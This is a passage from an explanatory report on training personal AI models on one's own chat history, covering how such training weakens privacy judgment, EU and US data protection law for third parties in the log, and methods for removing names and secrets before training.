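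This evidence is weaker than it looks. The proactive model now prefers the opposite answer, so a reversal near the output is partly the same test result measured again. The analysis covers only one model and only the proactive training, so the emotional conversations may have worked differently. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* also reports that no single direction can capture contextual privacy, because a model represents it along several dimensions.

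The privacy direction can still help find harmful training examples. Goel and colleagues scored each example by how far its activations point along that direction. A negative score means the example pushes the model away from withholding information. The most negative examples tended to be first-person accounts of feelings or experiences, developed over several turns, with an assistant that sympathized or said it felt the same. The lowest-scoring example they published (−4.4) shows a user describing feeling claustrophobic on a crowded train and the assistant replying that it likes its personal space too. Brief, businesslike exchanges scored higher, even when they contained personal facts.

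One possible reason is that long, affirming exchanges teach the model to build a lasting picture of the user, while in a businesslike exchange the model uses a fact for only one task. The published examples fit this explanation only loosely. A customer's complaint about misdelivered parcels scored −4.1. A user's gratitude for good friends scored −1.9, though it was more personal and the assistant warmly affirmed it.

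### How a personal log compares

A long personal history is likely to contain many exchanges that weaken a model's judgment about what to disclose when it is trained on them. The tenant, for example, has written about her anger at the landlord and her worries about her sister, and the assistant has usually sympathized. A user's history with a companion chatbot may consist almost entirely of such exchanges.

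Her log may also contain proactive replies like those in the main experiment. If the assistant had a memory feature, it sometimes brought up her health or her sister without being asked. This was usually harmless because she was the one reading the reply. But a model trained on her log is trained on thousands of replies in which any fact about her was acceptable to mention, and far fewer in which the assistant had to keep something from somebody else.

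Her letters are the exception, because each time the assistant wrote to the landlord and left out her health and her sister's divorce, it produced an example of good judgment. But if the notes are missing from the export, the training data doesn't show that the assistant had anything to leave out.

Nobody has measured the net effect of these influences, because no study of this kind has used one person's real conversation log. The emotional conversations came from many people and were tested on only two small models. All six models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and the scenarios mostly reflect American norms.

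### Training compared with reading

Goel and colleagues also put 32, 64, 128 or 256 of the same examples of proactive help in the models' context, without training on them, and found no statistically significant drop on either benchmark. They conclude that the collapse comes from changes to the weights. The comparison isn't quite even, since training used 3,000 examples, but the contrast with the 70.2% drop after training is large.

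So if the tenant puts old chats in the context instead of training on them, she probably won't weaken the model's judgment in this way, but she does give it more private facts to misuse. As Mireshghallah and colleagues added more facts that were inappropriate for the task to GPT-5's memory, it leaked steadily more of them.

Grouping stored memories by topic can reduce this risk a little. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used the part of PersistBench that tests whether memories from one area of life intrude on answers about another. With a plain list of memories, models failed 56.2% of the time on average. Grouping the memories under headings such as health and housing, with new headings added where needed, lowered the failure rate by 8.8 percentage points. Supplying only memories similar to the question lowered it to 24.4%,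 but the models then failed to use helpful memories 71.3% of the time, up from 23.3%.

### Reducing the damage

The first of two changes Goel and colleagues made to the training data was to remove the 10% of emotional conversations with the worst privacy scores. After retraining, the relative drop on PrivacyLens shrank from 24.3% to 14.9% in GPT-4o mini and from 20.4% to 11.1% in GPT-4.1 mini. The privacy scores presumably came from Llama, because OpenAI doesn't give outsiders access to its models' activations. If so, a trainer could use a small open model to screen data for a different model. The researchers don't report a comparison with removing a random 10%, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from choosing the right conversations.

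For a personal model, this filter may remove the conversations that someone rebuilding a companion most wants to keep.

The second change replaced some of the proactive replies with cautious ones. GPT-4o mini's score fell by 98.1% when all the replies were proactive, 92.6% when 90% were, 82.0% when 75% were, and 65.0% when half were. With an equal mixture, the model would have answered about 29% of the questions correctly, compared with 84% before training. Mixing might work better with ordinary emotional conversations, which did less damage on their own, but Goel and colleagues didn't report that test.

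Training can also improve a model's judgment directly. Schneier (2026), in *LLMs and Contextual Integrity*, describes a study by Lan and colleagues that used reinforcement learning on just 700 invented examples. This substantially reduced inappropriate disclosure in models of several sizes and families while maintaining their task performance. The improvement carried over to the PrivacyLens benchmark. A trainer could add a similar stage after training on a personal log, though it might undo some of what the model had learned about the user.

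The method rewards a model for including required pieces of text and leaving out restricted ones. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) criticizes this for reducing contextual privacy to whether listed items appear in the output. If the restricted item were "divorce", a letter asking the landlord for a second key could avoid the word but explain that the tenant's sister is moving in without her husband, and still receive the full reward.

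## Other people in the history: consent and the law

The tenant can decide to train a model on her own chat history. Her sister, her landlord and her colleagues also appear in it, but none of them agreed to the training, and most don't know the history exists.

European data protection law mostly exempts people who keep records about others for private use. But the exemption was written with letters and address books in mind, and a trained model can do things that neither can.

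### How other people enter a log

The log contains some people's own words, because the quickest way to get help with an email is to paste in the whole thing. The tenant's log, for example, holds her landlord's exact text. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) studied WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with older GPT models, whose users agreed to share their data in exchange for free access. They found that users had pasted in private emails and text messages, often about work or money. One of these reported the terms that a named person had just accepted in a negotiation. In another chat, a teacher gave a student's marks so that the chatbot could write a recommendation letter.

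Other people appear in the history because the user has a problem with them or is worried about them. One WildChat user had stopped texting his girlfriend over a video she posted with another boy, and asked whether that was wrong. Another wrote about feeling lonely while their parents were divorcing. Users would find it hard to get advice like this without describing the other person, and the history contains only the user's side. Participants quoted in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) had told chatbots things they wouldn't tell another person, because the chats felt private and free of judgment. A history may therefore contain secrets about other people that the user would never tell a friend.

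Group chats contain every member's messages and details about people outside the chat. Miller's model learned who was dating whom, though those partners presumably never wrote in the chat.

### What researchers have counted

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) studied the notes that ChatGPT's memory feature had saved on 80 regular users. The users had requested copies of their data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main EU privacy law, and donated them. The researchers found 2,050 notes in the histories of 65 users. For 96% of the notes, they detected no request from the user to remember anything.

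| What the note contained | Share of notes | Users with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 28% | 91% |
| Special-category data, such as health or religion | 7% | 54% |
| Psychological information, such as wishes or fears | 52% | 97% |

GPT-4o sorted the notes. On a sample of 100, it agreed with the researchers' own labels for the two legal categories only 74% of the time, so the figures in the first two rows are approximate. The 28% is probably also too low, because the GDPR counts any information relating to an identifiable person as personal data. A note that a user wants better self-control relates to the account's owner even if it doesn't name them.

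ChatGPT's memory has changed since then. Yildirim (2026), in *AI Chatbots Are Building an ‘Algorithmic Self-Portrait’ of You*, reports that in June 2026 OpenAI introduced a system that continually updates a profile of each user from past conversations. Users can review a summary, but OpenAI acknowledges that the summary may leave out some of what ChatGPT uses. The tenant therefore can't be sure that the summary shows everything the system has recorded about her sister.

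The WildChat figures are higher. Mireshghallah and colleagues ran a commercial detector on a sample of the chats and found identifying information in more than 70% of users' queries, although the curators had already tried to remove it. That figure overstates how often users exposed a real person, because the detector also flagged company names, web addresses and fictional characters' names. But almost 15% of queries touched on sensitive topics, such as drug use, that this kind of detector isn't designed to find.

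No published study seems to have counted the third parties in chat logs. Dash and colleagues found names in 41% of the notes with personal data, but didn't record whose names they were. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) gives examples of people disclosing others' details to ChatGPT, but no total. Mireshghallah and colleagues tried labeling quoted emails and messages in WildChat, which would have come closest to a count, but they dropped the label because fewer than 70% of the labels they checked were correct.

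Counting the other people in a chat history is hard because a name may belong to the user, a relative or a character in a story. "My boss" contains no name, but people who know the user can tell who it is.

### What a trained model adds to a diary

Few people would object to the tenant keeping a diary that records a sister's divorce. A model trained on the tenant's conversations differs from a diary because it could also write new messages in the sister's voice.

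*Crafting a Personalized Language Model from Instant Messaging Conversations* (2023) describes training GPT-3 on a WhatsApp history between two people. The same history could produce a copy of either person, depending on whose messages the model learned to write. A copy of a generally snarky friend replied only "No." to the author's opening line. Training on 10,000 pairs cost about $60.

Edward Donner trained a model on 240,000 text messages and found that it could convincingly imitate friends who had at least 1,000 messages in the data. A friend who sends three messages a day reaches that number in less than a year.

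These are the judgments of people who built the models and enjoyed them. In Guo and Metaxas's more careful test, the imitations worked much better on strangers than on people who knew the volunteer. The person imitated could still be harmed, because strangers include bank clerks, new employers, and anyone who has only dealt with the sister by email.

A model will also answer questions about people even when the log doesn't settle the answer. The WhatsApp guide suggests asking it to describe the personality of the person on the other side of the chat. When the guide's author asked a model trained to write in the author's style about its occupation, it replied that it was a French engineer living in Paris, but the author is a French scientist working in Paris. If the tenant asks her model whether her sister would lie to a judge, its answer will be about as reliable, and the wording won't show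 that it is a guess.

Finally, the tenant can't read through an adapter before sharing it, as she could with her diary. If she gives a friend the file, she has no list of what it contains about her sister, and the friend can query it as often as they like.

### The household exemption

The GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679*) applies to any automated processing of personal data, which includes training a model. Article 2 exempts what a person does "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Recital 18, part of the law's preamble, lists correspondence, address lists and social networking as examples. Under the recital, the exemption does not cover anything connected with professional or commercial activity.

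Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice limit the exemption. Both concerned an earlier directive with almost the same wording. Bodil Lindqvist, a volunteer in a Swedish parish, made a website at home that described her colleagues, including one who was working half-time because of an injured foot. She hadn't asked them. The court decided in 2003 that the exemption doesn't cover publishing information online for an indefinite number of people.

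František Ryneš put up a camera after attacks on his family's home in the Czech Republic, and it also filmed the public footpath and the house opposite. In 2014 the court held that this wasn't a purely household activity, because the camera pointed outwards from his private property, but that his reasons for filming could still count in his favour under the ordinary rules.

No court appears to have applied these judgments to a personal model. The likely results for the tenant, if she lived in the EU, are:

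| What she does | Does the exemption cover her? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trains at home and uses the model privately | Probably | It resembles keeping letters or a diary |
| Pays an online service to train it for her private use | Probably, but not the service | Recital 18 keeps companies that provide the means under the GDPR |
| Gives a few friends access | Unclear | The audience is small, but the information leaves her household |
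| Publishes the adapter | Almost certainly not | *Lindqvist* |
| Uses the model in her business or sells access | No | The activity is commercial |

Ryneš is the harder case to apply. His camera recorded strangers who had no dealings with him, while the tenant's log mostly records what people told her or did to her, which favours her. But if she connected the model to her inbox so that it learned from every message as it arrived, including those from strangers, her situation would be closer to his.

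A hobby can also quickly become a business. Miller's guide ends with an offer to train the same kind of model for other people for a few hundred dollars. Miller writes from the United States, but a similar offer in the EU would fall outside the exemption.

### What the law requires outside the exemption

Someone outside the exemption who decides why and how to process personal data is a controller, and most of the GDPR's duties fall on controllers. A company that trains a model only as the tenant instructs is normally a processor, which has fewer duties. If it also uses her log to improve its own models, it has chosen its own purpose and becomes a controller for that use.

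A controller needs a legal basis for using the sister's data, such as her consent or "legitimate interest". *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of EU data protection authorities, sets out a three-step test for legitimate interest. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. The processing must be necessary, with no less intrusive way to achieve the same thing. The sister's interests must not override the controller's.

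The second step could be difficult for a personal model to pass, because searching the log for relevant passages often works about as well as training on it, and the tenant can delete her sister's messages from the log at any time. At the third step, authorities consider what people reasonably expect. The sister probably expected the tenant to read her texts and perhaps show them to a husband or a friend, but not to make a model that writes like her.

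Under Article 14 of the GDPR, a controller that gets personal data from someone other than the person the data is about must tell that person, within a month at the latest, who is using the data, for what purpose, on what legal basis and where it came from. If the tenant used her model commercially, she would have to write to her sister, her landlord and every colleague whose details she had used. A colleague might first learn from this letter that the tenant had discussed the colleague's illness with a chatbot.

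A controller can skip notifying someone if doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The tenant has her sister's phone number, so she could hardly claim that. The exception is most useful to companies that train on millions of people's chats, because they hold data about the most strangers and may have no idea who "my sister" is.

Article 9 prohibits the use of special categories of data, with limited exceptions such as explicit consent. These include health, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, sex life and sexual orientation. In *Lindqvist*, the court treated the injured foot as health data. Divorce isn't one of the categories, so the sister's divorce may get less protection than a colleague's sprained ankle, even if it's what she most wants to keep private. However, the court reads the categories broadly. In 2022 it held that publishing the name of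 someone's spouse could reveal their sexual orientation.

The law is harder to satisfy when a dataset mixes sensitive and ordinary data. The EDPB points to a 2023 judgment against Meta about data collected in bulk, where the sensitive items could not be separated at the time of collection. If such a dataset contains one sensitive item and no exception applies, the prohibition on processing sensitive data covers the whole set. A long chat history almost certainly contains such an item. A trainer can separate items before training, so there is a legal as well as a moral reason to filter the log.

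### When the model itself is personal data

Data protection law can still apply to a model after training, even though the weights contain numbers instead of names. In response to a question from the Irish data protection authority, the European Data Protection Board said that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous.

The opinion concludes, for example, that a generative model fine-tuned on recordings of a person's voice to mimic that voice can't be anonymous. It treats any model designed to answer questions about a specific person using its training data the same way. A model that writes in a friend's style is the closest text equivalent of the voice model.

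A model trained only on the assistant's replies isn't designed to do either. The EDPB considers such a model anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract personal data from it or get personal data through ordinary queries, using any means people are reasonably likely to use. Adapters readily store repeated strings, so a model trained on an unfiltered personal log would have trouble meeting this standard. The EDPB also counts inaccurate information that a model infers about a real person as personal data.

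So someone who shares the adapter is sharing personal data, even after deleting the original chats. People whose data a controller has used unlawfully can ask for its erasure, as Velli (2024) notes in a commentary on the opinion. The tenant can delete the adapter file, remove her sister's messages from the log and train again for a few dollars, while a company that has trained a large general model on the same messages can't remove them cheaply.

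The opinion also affects people who use a model that somebody else trained. A business that downloads a stranger's adapter should check where the training data came from and whether an authority has found the training unlawful. The GDPR would no longer apply to running the model if the original trainer had made it anonymous, but that is unrealistic for a model meant to store information about particular people.

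The EDPB wrote the opinion as guidance for national authorities, and a court could disagree with it.

### Changes under negotiation

The rules may soon become easier for companies. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. On October 21, 2026, the member states agreed on their position (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026).

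*EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) reports that the member states rejected a narrower definition of personal data that the Commission had wanted, but accepted new rules that would allow sensitive data in AI training, subject to safeguards. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that companies with a legitimate interest could also train on personal data without first replacing the names, and that people would keep a right to object.

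None of this was in force in early December 2026. Rudl expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February, and negotiations between the institutions can start only after that. Private hobbyists would notice little difference, since the exemption already covers most of what they do. The right to object is weak protection for third parties, because the sister would first have to find out that a company was training on the tenant's chats about her.

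### The United States

The United States has no general federal law like the GDPR. California's consumer privacy law applies to businesses above certain thresholds, so it doesn't cover a tenant who trains a model for herself. If she published the model, her sister might be able to sue under state law for the disclosure of private facts or the use of the sister's identity. Those claims usually require publicity or some gain to the person sued, so they don't fit a model that stays on a laptop.

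Medical information loses its usual protection once it is in a chat. *Engagement-Optimized Care* points out that HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, doesn't cover chatbot conversations, and that courts can order companies to produce them. A doctor who learns of an illness from the tenant's colleague has a legal duty to keep it confidential, but that duty doesn't apply if the colleague tells the tenant, who then asks a chatbot how to help.

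### What providers' terms allow

Users also have a contract with the company whose assistant they used. OpenAI's terms of December 2024 require users to have all the rights and permissions needed for whatever they submit. Under those terms, the tenant promised that she was entitled to paste in her landlord's email. She almost certainly didn't ask the landlord for permission, and few users would think to.

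The same terms give users ownership of the replies, as far as OpenAI is concerned, but forbid using them to develop models that compete with OpenAI. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms similarly barred using its services to build or train competing products. Whether a private adapter competes with ChatGPT is open to interpretation. The user who rebuilt Luca no longer needed OpenAI for that companion, but nobody was selling the replacement. Someone who offers such models to customers has a much weaker argument that they aren't competing. Terms change often, so a trainer should read the current ones.

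Ownership of a reply doesn't determine the rights of the people described in it. OpenAI can give up its claim to a letter that quotes the landlord, but it can't give permission on the landlord's behalf.

Companies may also train their own models on the tenant's log. Lorrie Cranor, a privacy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University whom Yildirim interviewed, advises people to assume this unless they have a licence with explicit limits, such as one through an employer. Keeping a personal model at home therefore doesn't prevent a company from training on the sister's details once the tenant has typed them into its chatbot.

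### Whose history it is

Nobody needs permission to remember other people. The tenant may reread her sister's messages, write about the divorce in a diary and ask a friend for advice about it, and a private model could be seen as one more way to use what she already knows. A strict consent rule would also give a veto to people who shouldn't have one, such as an abusive former partner, who could forbid her to use the messages that record the abuse. And she couldn't get consent from everyone, because a long log mentions hundreds of people, many of whom she couldn't find.

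One argument for the sister is that she told the tenant these things in confidence, and under contextual integrity those terms still apply when the information moves somewhere else. She also wrote half of their conversation, so it isn't obvious why the tenant alone should decide what happens to it. An English court ruled on a similar question in *Pope v Curll* (1741), holding that the recipient of a letter owns the paper but that this doesn't give them the right to publish the words.

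Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Hoboken and colleagues (2017), in *An Assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications*, suggested a compromise that fits personal models rather well. They advised the European Parliament on a proposed message confidentiality law, which never passed. They recommended a household exception only for processing that the user had specifically requested and that didn't disproportionately affect the rights of the other people in the conversation. They also wanted lawmakers to consider people who are merely mentioned in an email.

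Under that test, the amount of harm to the other person matters more than whether the model stays on the tenant's laptop. An assistant trained on its own past replies, with the worst secrets removed, does the sister little harm as long as only the tenant uses it. A model that writes as the sister affects her much more, even if it never leaves the laptop, because the tenant can make it apologize, confess or flirt. Asking her permission seems a reasonable minimum for that kind of model, and it is practical because she is the only person to ask and the tenant knows how to reach her.

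The WhatsApp guide likewise tells readers to get the other person's permission, to be explicit about the privacy and moral implications, and to delete the model after use. Miller seems to have shown the group-chat model to the friends only once it worked, and reports that they enjoyed it for hours. Their approval counts for something, but a friend who disliked the idea would have had to ask Miller to destroy a finished project that everyone else found funny, which is harder than turning down a proposal.

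Even freely given permission covers only part of the data. The sister can agree to the use of her own messages but not to the use of what they reveal about her husband. She may also change her mind after the divorce. Respecting that decision means replacing the adapter, which the tenant can do only if she has kept the log and knows which messages are from or about her sister.

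## Removing other people and secrets from the data

If the tenant's sister refuses or changes her mind, the tenant has to find every message that reveals something about her, including messages that never use her name. No single tool does this well. A workable order is to list the people in the log, drop the riskiest kinds of conversation, remove credentials, remove duplicates, and then edit the remaining mentions. Editing comes last because it is the slowest and least reliable step, and the earlier steps leave less text to edit.

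The tenant should work on a copy of the log on her own computer, since an online anonymization service would receive all the secrets she wants to remove. *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) argues for local models but warns that simply moving an existing method to a small model can ruin the text's usefulness.

### Listing people and accounts

Few users filter sensitive details out of their messages as they type. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) watched ten computer science students use a simulated ChatGPT. The students concentrated on their tasks and showed little concern for privacy until a panel flagged the sensitive details.

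The list needs one entry per person, with every name, nickname, email address, username and description that refers to them. The tenant's sister might appear as "Mia", "M" and "my sister". The tenant can start from her contacts, run a name detector, and search for words such as "boss" and "ex". A language model can then read each conversation and suggest people she missed. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim et al., 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 96% of the people whom human annotators had identified in court judgments and online posts. Those tests used single documents, but a conversation history can mention the same person in many chats, and the tenant may be the only one who knows that "M" in one chat is "my sister" in another two years later.

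The list misses people who are implied but never mentioned directly, as in a question about who will have the children at Christmas. The tenant should also search for her own requests to forget something. Hayashi and Shin conclude that such requests must be applied to the stored history itself.

### Dropping whole categories

The second step removes whole conversations about health, legal disputes and children, along with documents that other people wrote. This removes secrets that no detector would recognize, such as a chat about custody with no names in it, but it misses passing mentions, such as the user's sister's chemotherapy in a question about train times.

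Sorting by topic can help find these conversations. *Privacy-Aware, Public-Aligned* (2025) grouped similar sentences from about 89,000 hospital discharge summaries, looked for groups that might carry privacy risks, and reviewed the reports they came from.

The categories of data to remove shouldn't be too broad. Much of the tenant's log concerns a dispute with her landlord, so removing everything legal would leave little to train on. She could remove conversations about her sister's divorce and keep her own letters about repairs, which are also the log's best examples of withholding private facts from a recipient.

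Other people's documents are easier to decide about. If a tenant pasted in an email from her landlord, the model doesn't need the landlord's exact words to learn how she replies. She can replace the email with a one-line summary so that her reply still makes sense. *IDP-Bench* (2026) treats such material as belonging to several people at once, and gives the example of a journalist who pasted WhatsApp messages into a chatbot to get help with an article.

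Deleting only the name at the bottom of an email may not hide who wrote it. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text, with no web search, and asked who wrote it. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of 15,000 anonymous peer reviews that had never been public. Success depended on how much of a person's writing the model had probably seen, and Claude Opus 5.5 named the writer of fewer than 2% of texts by people it said it didn't know. This method might therefore identify a colleague with a long-running blog, but probably not a landlord who has never published anything.

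### Removing credentials and duplicates

The next step is to remove passwords, access keys and account numbers. Software can find most card numbers and email addresses by their format, and the tenant can search directly for values she knows, such as her door code. Both methods miss secrets that are described rather than written out, such as "the code is Mum's birthday backwards". The most reliable fix is to change the passwords and codes before training, so that any left in the data no longer work.

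Removing duplicates after the credentials are gone reduces how many times the model trains on a secret and how many passages the tenant has to check. This order works better because letters that differed only in a reference number are now identical. Deduplication still misses facts restated in new words, and *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models can memorize text from repeated passages that differ considerably.

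### Why name detectors miss "my sister's oncologist"

A name detector labels stretches of text as people, places, organizations and so on. It misses "my sister's oncologist" because the phrase contains no name, even though it suggests that the sister has cancer. To catch it, a tool has to identify the speaker and which sister they mean, and link oncologists to cancer.

Detectors also miss actual names. *EmotionLines* (2018), which presents a collection of dialogues labelled by emotion, reports that a detector left lowercase names, foreign names and email addresses in private chats.

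Oh and colleagues tested how well masking direct identifiers, such as names, hides personal facts in 144 court judgments. A detector masked every mention of 99.7% of the identifiers, but a language model that read the masked text could still infer about two thirds of the personal facts in the originals.

They also tested a method in which a language model repeatedly removes clues about one chosen person. In court judgments, five of the six models protected that person better than they protected everyone in the document taken together, by up to 11 percentage points. In short online posts the pattern reversed, because changing "Married life with Lisa" to "Life with others" hid both people. An instruction to remove the tenant's details may therefore leave her sister exposed. Running the anonymizer once for each person on the list should help.

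### What 95% recall leaves behind

Recall is the share of sensitive mentions that a tool finds. If the log contains 2,000 such mentions and the tool's recall is 95%, it misses 2,000 × 0.05 = 100 of them. If misses are independent, the chance that it removes every copy of a fact stated 20 times is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

so 64% of such facts survive somewhere. A 95% chance of removing all 20 copies requires recall of 99.7%.

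Many tools have a recall well below 95%. *Anonymous-by-Construction* (Albanese, Ronco and D'Ippolito, 2026) tested several on customer service chats containing invented personal details. Microsoft's Presidio, a widely used detector, reached 56% and Google's equivalent 65%. Two language models small enough to run locally reached 99%. At that rate, 20 of the 2,000 mentions would remain, and 82% of facts stated 20 times would have every mention removed. The test counted names, addresses and account numbers, so recall would be lower for phrases like "my sister's oncologist".

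A detector's misses are correlated. If it misses the nickname "Mimi" once, it will probably miss it every time, so running the same tool again won't help much. Clustered misses also make memorization more likely. If misses were independent, one copy of a fact stated 20 times would remain on average, and in their main experiment Noor and colleagues rarely extracted strings that had appeared only once. If the tool misses all 20 copies, the model trains on the fact as often as it would have without the tool.

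The tenant should therefore search the cleaned log for everything on her list, then read a random sample. If a sample of 300 messages contains no missed mention, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all messages contain one.

### Deleting, replacing or rewriting what remains

Suppose the tenant wrote, "Mia starts chemo on Friday, so I need the boiler fixed by then."

| Method | Result | What it preserves | What it can leak |
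|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "I need the boiler fixed by Friday." | The request | Little here, but clues in other messages remain |
| Consistent pseudonym | "Anna starts chemo on Friday, so I need the boiler fixed by then." | Her reason, her wording and the link to other messages about the same person | The illness, and Anna's identity to anyone who knows the family |
| Synthetic rewriting | "Someone at home is unwell, so the heating has to work by the weekend." | Roughly why it is urgent | Any detail the rewriter keeps, and sometimes the writer's identity |

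Albanese and colleagues found that deletion can badly damage training data. One tool that deleted words a language model considered improbable reached 98% recall, but a model reading the result answered only 26% of questions about specific details correctly. It answered 75% correctly when the same tool inserted substitutes instead, and 93% and 96% with the two local language models. The researchers had translated the substitutes back before scoring, and the test covered only 50 conversations.

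They also trained a small model on the cleaned chats to predict each conversation's tone on a scale from −1 to 1. Its average error was 0.417 when the cleaning deleted words and at most 0.055 when it replaced them with substitutes. The deletion tool achieved its recall by also removing many harmless words, so deleting selected sentences by hand should do less damage.

Visible placeholders can also help an attacker recover the original values. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports that in a 100-query trial, a language model recovered 1.53% of values replaced with visible placeholders and none of those replaced with realistic substitutes.

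Pseudonyms keep relationships intact only if each person has the same one throughout. Albanese and colleagues' method processes one message at a time, so it may give the same person different pseudonyms in different messages. A lookup table that matches each real name to one pseudonym solves this. Software can also use the table to restore the real names in the model's replies. Otherwise the tenant's assistant will call her sister by a pseudonym, such as Anna. Anyone with the table can reverse the pseudonyms, so the tenant should store it apart from the adapter.

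Another option is to refer to people by their role. *CompanionBench* (2026), which draws on tens of thousands of real conversations, uses references such as "the user's mother", removes employers and schools, and replaces exact ages with age bands. This works much better when nobody knows who the user is. A personal adapter usually has a known owner, so "the user's sister" may identify one woman. Changing her name makes her harder for strangers to find, but people who know the user can still connect facts in the data to her unless those facts are removed.

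A model can rewrite whole messages instead of only removing identifiers. In *RealCompanion* (2026), Behnam, Huang and colleagues published ten people's conversations with an AI companion, with their consent, after a model had rewritten all 27,218 messages. The rewriting kept what people said and why, and replaced names consistently. The researchers still warn that text can reveal who wrote it after identifiers are removed. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) also reports that several rewriting tools had a negligible effect on attempts to link anonymized prompts to the people who wrote them.

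Rewriting the user's own messages would also remove the voice that some trainers want to copy. *EmotionLines* used a hired editor to rewrite only the messages from participants' friends. This approach suits a personal log because it preserves the user's wording.

### Re-identification from what remains

Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, compared these approaches on 53 real interviews. An AI agent had already identified the speakers by searching the web. The researchers cleaned the interviews in different ways, then had three models try to identify the speakers again. They also checked how much information about the speakers and their views survived.

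| Treatment | Re-identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, brief instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Repeated rewriting against a simulated attacker | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, using risky details found for each interview | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Word-by-word replacement with strong differential privacy | 0 | 0% |

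In AURA, the researchers' own method, a model with web search first lists the details that could identify this particular speaker. Later steps mask those details, write several sets of replacements and choose the version that reveals the least. Two open Qwen models did about as well as GPT-4.1 at the masking and rewriting, so the tenant could run those steps at home, but the first step still used an online model.

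Krčo and colleagues also found that anonymizers work much better when given a complete list of the kinds of detail to remove. They generated medical, meeting and chatbot conversations from US census records, and counted a person as re-identified if an attacker recovered a direct identifier or enough other details to single them out. With the complete list, repeated rewriting left 2% of people identifiable when details appeared in standard form. With a random third of the list, it left 44%. GPT-4.1 with a standard anonymization prompt left 26% identifiable when details appeared in standard form, but 58% when the text used slang, odd formatting or partial masking.

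Attackers can often identify people even when their names are removed. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) generated interviews based on real people who had described themselves on Reddit. Masking names in 143 of these interviews lowered the average attacker's success from 75.1% to 62.0%, but 85.3% of the people were still identified by at least one of 12 attackers. Also paraphrasing the text lowered the average to 45.9%. Plausible false details lowered it to 34.2%, although some attackers noticed the contradictions and dismissed them as transcription errors. Wen and Li attribute the remaining risk to ordinary phrasing, such as a job description combined with a project and a time span.

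All these people had left traces online that a search could match, so the percentages don't apply to a user's sister with no public profile. The people most likely to recognize her already know her and can do so without a search engine.

Removing only rare words isn't enough either. In July 2026 the European Commission set rules for anonymizing Google searches before Google shares them with competitors. Every name or word in a query must appear in searches by at least 50 signed-in users. Sánchez, Manzanares-Salor and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *Anonymous in Name Only*, examined six months of data treated this way and could still re-identify people with little effort.

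Under three tests in the EDPB's 2026 guidelines, anonymous data should not let anyone isolate one person's record, link two records about the same person, or draw specific inferences about someone. A personal log can hardly pass the second test because all its records come from one known user. Cleaning the log reduces the harm to other people, but the tenant shouldn't treat the result as anonymous.

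### Asking for consent

The best time to ask people for consent is after listing them and before editing the data, because their answers determine what to remove. The tenant can start with people whose messages the model will learn to write, then ask those whose secrets she wants to keep in the data. Removing everyone else's details is simpler than asking for their consent. She should also remove, without asking, the details of anyone it would be unsafe to contact and of young children, who can't give meaningful consent.

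A useful request for consent describes one specific use. The tenant might tell her sister that she wants to train an assistant on their messages, and that it will run on her own laptop, nobody else will use it, and it won't write as her sister. She should mention that the model might repeat a message word for word. Li and colleagues similarly advise people who publish interviews to tell participants about the remaining risk of re-identification. If the tenant later wants to share the adapter or have the assistant write as her sister, she has to ask again. She should record the date and what her sister agreed to, and treat silence as a no.

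A refusal is harder to honour in a shared thread. Suppose six friends write equally often, at random, and the trainer splits their chat into sessions of eight messages. If one friend refuses, dropping every session in which that friend speaks leaves (5/6)⁸, or 23%, of the sessions. Deleting only the friend's messages keeps 83% of the messages, but the others' replies may quote or reveal what that friend said. A reasonable compromise is to delete the friend's messages and any direct answers to them, then drop the sessions that are mainly about that friend. As with the hospital records, keeping the messages in the data but excluding them from the loss isn't enough.

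### After training

The adapter needs the same protection as the original log. The tenant should encrypt it, keep it off public model-sharing sites and limit who can query it. She could also train a separate adapter for letters to outsiders, using only text she is willing to let them see.

She also needs a record that links each training example to its original conversation, the people mentioned and any permission they gave. It should also list the version of the data used for each adapter. If her sister later asks for deletion, the tenant can find the relevant examples, remove them, and train a new adapter from the original base model. Continuing from the old adapter would carry over what it had learned from the removed examples. The record names everyone in the log, so it needs encryption too.

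The deletion has to cover the old adapter, any full model she merged it into, the exported archive, the cleaned dataset, searchable notes and backups. If she has trained on chats with the old model, those chats may repeat the sister's details and need the same search.

Retraining an adapter takes an afternoon and costs about $2 at the prices Alex paid. The new adapter was never trained on the deleted examples, so nobody has to test whether it has forgotten them. The tenant still has to check that she found every example that needed deleting.

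Machine unlearning is meant to remove information from a trained model without retraining it from scratch, usually by training it further to stop producing certain answers. It is attractive for large models that cost millions to retrain, but the information often remains in the weights. In 2024, Deeb and Roger took models that had gone through unlearning and fine-tuned them on some of the removed facts. The models recovered 88% of their pre-unlearning accuracy on removed facts that were not in the fine-tuning data.

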